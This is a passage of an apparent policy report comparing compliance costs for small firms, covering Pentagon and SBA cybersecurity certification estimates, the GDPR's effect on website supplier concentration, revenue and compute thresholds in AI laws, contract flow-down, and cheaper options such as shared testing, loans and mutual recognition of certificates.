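| Level 2 self-assessment, over three years | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Level 2 outside assessment, over three years | $104,670 | $117,768 |
| Level 3, installing the extra controls | $2.7 million | $21.1 million |
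| Level 3, running the extra controls, each year | $490,000 | $4.12 million |

At Level 1, a small company pays more than a larger one, both in dollars and as a share of revenue. The Pentagon assumed that a small company would hire an outside computer specialist at $260 an hour, while a larger company would use its own at $97. For an outside assessment at Level 2, the small company pays the assessor about $31,000 and its own consultants about $46,000. It also needs 122 hours of a director's time, or roughly three working weeks, which is a noticeable loss for a five-person company.

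The Level 3 figures show that some costs rise with company size. A larger company pays about eight times as much to install the controls, but its revenue may well be hundreds of times higher.

The Pentagon's estimate of $104,670 is lower than the SBA's $593,800 for total compliance mainly because it leaves out the cost of the Level 1 and Level 2 controls themselves. Contracts had required those controls since the end of 2017, so the Pentagon did not count them as a cost of the new rule. It also assumed that every company would pass at the first attempt. CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base* explains that a company that has never met the standard may need new login tools, encryption, a separate network and security staff, which can cost more than the assessment.

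That doesn't explain the whole difference, though. A company needs the same controls whether it assesses itself or is assessed by an outsider, so an outside assessment should add only the cost of the check. It adds about $67,000 by the Pentagon's figures. The SBA puts a self-assessed company's total at $388,600, so an outside assessment adds about $205,000 by its figures, three times as much. The SBA's announcement gives no method that would account for the gap.

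One company's quote falls between the two estimates. Lyndon Lattie of SmartCert told Congress in November that his five-person company had been quoted just under $200,000 to prepare, pay the assessor and make any repairs needed to pass, according to MeriTalk. This is only one quote, but it suggests that the SBA's figure is closer to a bad case than a typical one.

The more useful estimate depends on the company. The Pentagon's suits a contractor that already complies with its contract, but many don't. CSIS cites a 2022 inspector general review in which all ten research contractors examined had violated the standard. The SBA's approach is more realistic for such contractors, although part of the cost is money they should have spent years ago. A newcomer had no earlier obligation to comply, and has to pay for everything before it wins its first contract.

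When the Pentagon suspended outside assessments in July, its chief information officer cited the SBA's reports as evidence of "prohibitive compliance costs", according to the Department of War. Yet about two thirds of the SBA's total would remain even without an outside assessor, according to Summit 7's *CMMC Phase 2 Suspended with 60 Day Review. What Happens Next?* (2026). Summit 7 sells compliance services, but its arithmetic is right. Even under the lower estimate, the burden is not trivial. The Pentagon put the rule's total cost at about $4 billion a year and concluded that many small companies would feel a significant effect, as GAO, Congress's auditor, recorded.

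*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites one estimate that complying with the EU AI Act could make up as much as 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and another that it could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. The 17 per cent figure dates from 2021, before the Act was final, and was meant for a company that had none of the required practices in place. A developer that already tests its product and keeps records would pay much less.

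### What websites did after the GDPR

Small suppliers can also lose business because their customers become cautious. The best evidence comes from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which regulators could enforce from 25 May 2018. Websites use outside suppliers for advertising, visitor statistics and video, and the GDPR made a careless supplier a legal risk to the site.

Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed more than 27,000 popular sites. Their software opened each home page as if from France and recorded which suppliers the page contacted. They scanned the sites just before the deadline and 13 more times until December.

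One week after the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4, a fall of 15 per cent. Three quarters of the fall came within days of the deadline. Concentration, measured by the index that Cen and colleagues used for AI companies, rose by 17 per cent, equivalent to a market going from 69 equal suppliers to 58. In advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely, it rose by 25 per cent. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival, and then dropped one of them, kept Google 98.9 per cent of the time. Among suppliers other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell by 6 per cent.

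The researchers had no good control group, because the GDPR also changed how sites outside Europe treated European visitors, so they compared the same sites before and after. They trust the first week's results most. By the end of 2018, the number of suppliers and overall concentration were both back to about their old levels. In advertising, sites still used 6 per cent fewer suppliers, and concentration was still 6 per cent higher. Since the use of suppliers had been growing for years, the lasting effect could be larger than these figures suggest. But regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, and sites may have stopped worrying.

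Other studies of the GDPR find modest average costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports a 2.1 per cent fall in technology companies' profits and a 26 per cent cut in stored data that raised production costs by only 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. It describes the uneven burden on small firms as the more reliable finding.

The preference for well-known suppliers probably carries over to AI. A model developer that must vouch for its data suppliers has the same reason to keep the best-known one and drop the rest, especially just before a deadline. The effect might be strongest among data suppliers, where Cen and colleagues found less concentration than among model developers. A small supplier could easily lose a customer despite being careful, because the customer has no cheap way to check.

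The effect would probably differ in size for AI suppliers. A website with 14 suppliers can remove one in an afternoon, whereas an app developer that changes its language model has to test the product again. The GDPR also discouraged sharing data with anyone, while most safety duties concern how a supplier works, so a small supplier with good evidence of safe practices could gain customers. Johnson and colleagues measured market shares but not the quality of the suppliers that sites dropped. If those suppliers were careless, some concentration may be worth having. But concentration also exposes more customers to one supplier's mistake, as happened to four developers that shared Irregular's test environments.

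### Who falls below the thresholds

Legislators usually protect small firms by exempting them. California's SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about a new model and report critical incidents, but only the large ones must publish a full safety framework. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same revenue threshold for their heaviest duties.

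The fixed-cost argument doesn't justify an exemption threshold as high as $500 million in revenue. If a developer can reasonably spend 1 per cent of its revenue on compliance, it can afford a $600,000 programme once its revenue reaches $60 million. At $400 million, the same programme costs 0.15 per cent of revenue, but the developer is exempt. Revenue is also a poor measure of what a start-up can afford if it has raised billions from investors and sold nothing.

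A compute threshold handles that start-up better. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training with 10²⁶ operations then takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs roughly $140 million. Any company that can pay this can also afford a safety team, even if it has only 30 employees. But a compute threshold misses harm that needs little computing, such as the misalignment caused by training GPT-4o on a few thousand examples, and it will apply to smaller companies as chips get cheaper.

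The EU AI Act relies more on lighter duties than on full exemptions. A small provider of a high-risk system can file simplified technical documentation and fit its quality management to its size, but it must still reach the level of protection the Act requires. For most breaches, the maximum fine is the higher of €15 million and 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but for a small company it is the lower of the two. A small company with a turnover of €20 million therefore risks at most €600,000 for such a breach, instead of €15 million.

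The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, extends several of these reliefs to "small mid-caps". These are companies that are too large to count as small businesses but have fewer than 750 staff and either at most €150 million in turnover or at most €129 million in assets. The amendment also postponed the duties for high-risk systems, for large companies as well as small ones, to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

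GSA's AI clause and the Pentagon's certification base a company's duties on the information it handles, not its size, so a three-person firm that holds patients' recordings has to protect them. Europe and GSA also make exceptions for some open models and components, whose authors often give them away and can't control what users do with them.

Whether a small company with a dangerous role escapes varies with the approach:

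| Approach | Small evaluator | Small data supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold | Escapes | Escapes |
| Compute threshold | Escapes | Escapes |
| EU relief by company size | Must agree to help the maker of a high-risk system it works on | The same |
| Duties tied to the buyer's data | Escapes unless its tests use that data | Escapes unless it holds that data |
| Exception for open models | Unaffected unless it publishes a model | Unaffected unless it publishes a model |

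The American state laws regulate companies that train frontier models, so changing the revenue threshold would not bring in evaluators such as Irregular or data suppliers such as Mercor. The EU AI Act's rule on written agreements comes closer to covering evaluators, because the Act's preamble lists model testing and evaluation among the services the rule is meant to include. However, the rule applies only to high-risk systems, so it would usually not cover a test of a general-purpose model's hacking ability.

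The exception for open models matters more for toolmakers. Nothing in the table would require the volunteers behind a library such as LiteLLM to check their code. That is probably right legally, because they would stop publishing if they had a duty they couldn't meet. Somebody who profits from the library then has to check the code.

Officials could instead designate the companies whose failures would do the most damage. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends something similar for India, whose data protection law lets the government designate "significant" processors of data and give them heavier duties. It warns that the government might designate the wrong companies, which could also happen with AI. But designation would let a regulator impose duties on a 50-person evaluator that tests models for four of the largest developers. Those duties need not be burdensome, since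 the connection check that Irregular's tests lacked might take an hour.

### Duties that arrive by contract

An exempt company may still have to comply because its customer requires it. ACT (2026), a trade association for small software companies, described this pressure in its comments on GSA's June draft. Its typical member has fewer than ten developers, no compliance staff and no lawyer. Such a firm must accept whatever flow-down terms a prime contractor copies into the contract or lose the work. A single review of those terms by an outside lawyer can use up a meaningful share of the profit on a government order.

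ACT gave several examples of how the draft would have reached firms that nobody seemed to be aiming at:

- A security researcher who "tests" a model might have counted as its developer, even without seeing any government data.
- The author of a free database program might have counted as an integrator.
- A firm that added a language model to an existing product could have come under the clause in the middle of a contract.
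- An exemption for "common commercial products" might have covered ChatGPT but not a small company's specialised medical model.

The last example would have done the opposite of what an exemption is meant to do. The draft also defined a material change as anything that "could affect" security or performance. ACT replied that modern software changes hundreds of times a day, some of them automatically, and asked GSA to count only changes likely to matter.

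Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple supplied more than half of ACT's funding, so ACT does not speak only for small firms. But GSA's final clause largely removed the first two problems by limiting flow-down to subcontractors that handle government data, which suggests that the agency took such complaints seriously. The limit applies only to GSA's own terms, so a cautious prime contractor can still send the full list to every subcontractor.

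CSIS reports that prime defence contractors, and some government tenders, increasingly demand Level 2 cybersecurity compliance from small subcontractors whose work doesn't currently involve controlled information, in case they receive some later. Based on the Pentagon's estimates, three years at Level 1 cost a small company about $18,000, while an outside assessment at Level 2 costs about $105,000. The higher requirement therefore costs the subcontractor around $87,000 more, plus the cost of implementing 95 additional controls. CSIS compares the practice to insurance. The subcontractor pays for the prime contractor's protection, so it is not surprising that prime contractors ask for too much of it.

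Government relief reaches these firms slowly. In Redspin's summer survey, only 10.6 per cent of subcontractors said that their prime contractors had paused certification demands after the Pentagon's suspension, and 76.6 per cent had heard nothing, according to MeriTalk. Summit 7 reports that one division of L3Harris had given suppliers about 80 working days to produce Level 2 certificates. A company that gives up defence work may still face similar requirements before long. According to Holland & Knight, a proposed federal rule would apply requirements from the same security standard to controlled information under all federal contracts.

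To stop customers from undoing an exemption through their contracts, a legislature could forbid them to pass on duties that don't fit the supplier's work, but courts would struggle to decide which duties fit. Requiring the customer to pay for anything beyond the legal minimum would be simpler. A prime contractor that had to pay the $87,000 itself would consider more carefully whether a firm that sees only a timetable needs Level 2.

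### Cheaper ways to meet the same standard

The most convincing evidence for customer-funded checks comes from clothing factories. After the Rana Plaza building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013 and killed more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing companies signed a binding safety agreement. Each company helped pay for a shared team of inspectors in proportion to how much it bought, up to $500,000 a year, and promised to make sure its suppliers could afford repairs. One inspection served all of a factory's customers. The organisation running the agreement later reported that factories had fixed more than 90 per cent of the hazards found in the first inspections. It was reporting on its own work, and the threat of losing every major customer at once must have helped persuade factories to make the repairs.

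The economist Laura Boudreau tested a related scheme in a randomised experiment with 84 Bangladeshi factories. A group of foreign buyers enforced a local law on workplace safety committees at some factories and delayed enforcement at the others. Enforcement increased compliance and slightly improved measures of safety, with no detectable loss of productivity or jobs. The better-managed factories benefited most, so poorly managed suppliers may need practical help as well as inspection.

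AI companies could share tests in much the same way. Suppose a set of test recordings for drug names costs $120,000 to build and $5,000 to run on each product. An app developer would pay $125,000 alone, but ten sharing the set would pay $17,000 each. As with a shared evaluator, a mistake in the set would affect all ten, so each developer should add a few cases from its own hospitals.

Companies can also pool money to support free libraries such as LiteLLM. OpenSSL, a free encryption library, received about $2,000 a year in donations before programmers discovered a serious flaw, Heartbleed, in 2014. A dozen technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, then each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years to a fund that paid for OpenSSL developers and a review of its code. The fund shows that competitors will share such a cost, at least after a disaster. If 1,000 companies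 that use LiteLLM split a $100,000 review, each would pay $100, but most would prefer to let the others pay.

Another way to save money is to let the supplier work in a secure environment that someone else runs. At the November hearing, Lattie and another contractor proposed online workspaces where suppliers could use sensitive information without storing it. The manufacturer Allison Giddens liked the idea but said machinists still need printed drawings on the shop floor. Data suppliers have less of that problem, since their staff could correct transcripts inside the hospital's own system. The US Army is trying a similar approach for small suppliers in its NCODE programme. Summit 7, which works on the programme, promises secure systems for much less than the usual cost but reports no results.

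The EU offers small companies priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can develop a product under a regulator's supervision. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also lists training, standard templates and a help desk with a tool for checking which duties apply. It is too soon to measure the effect of this support on AI companies. In British finance, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues found that start-ups entering the regulator's sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital over the next two years than comparable firms that did not. This finding does not show whether the start-ups' products were safer.

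Advice is cheaper still. CTSBDC's *CMMC Phase II Requirements Suspended* offers small companies in Connecticut a free adviser and suggests keeping a simple file of policies, screenshots, and records of training and completed repairs. ACT asked GSA for plain guidance and model contract wording that small firms could adopt without much legal review. Neither has evidence of how much these measures save, though standard wording should spare many small firms from paying lawyers to read slightly different versions of the same clause.

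Small companies often have trouble with the timing of the cost as well as its size. CSIS suggests ten-year government loans for one-off expenses, which companies could repay through the prices of their contracts. At 6 per cent interest, a $600,000 loan would cost the company with $3 million in revenue about $82,000 a year, or 2.7 per cent of its revenue, instead of 20 per cent in the first year. Loans help newcomers most, because they have to buy the systems before they know whether they will win any work, while established contractors may already have them. Grant programmes for manufacturers in Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon can already be used for certification costs.

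Phased deadlines are also supposed to help smaller developers. Friedman (2025) reports in *DOD considers costs for small businesses to comply with CMMC AQ requirements* that the Pentagon chose a three-year rollout partly to limit the financial impact on small companies. But according to BDO's *Defense Contractors Face a New Reality*, the Pentagon expected the CMMC rule to affect 1,104 small companies in the first year, 5,565 in the second, 18,554 in the third and 229,818 from the fourth year on, which put more than nine tenths of them in the last phase. Most would have needed only a self-assessment, but the rest would have competed for the same few assessors. A better schedule would give each company its own date, perhaps based on how sensitive its work is, and spread the dates evenly.

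When customers recognise existing certificates, suppliers don't have to pay twice for the same check. The Pentagon expects an assessor to charge $31,000, so a small supplier would pay $155,000 if five customers each demanded their own assessment. If all five accepted one assessment, the supplier would save $124,000 and keep the same controls. The savings can be larger for cloud services, since ACT cites industry estimates of $250,000 to several million dollars for a FedRAMP authorisation and often more than $50,000 a year to maintain it. Customers of a data supplier still have to check the quality of the data, which a security certificate does not cover.
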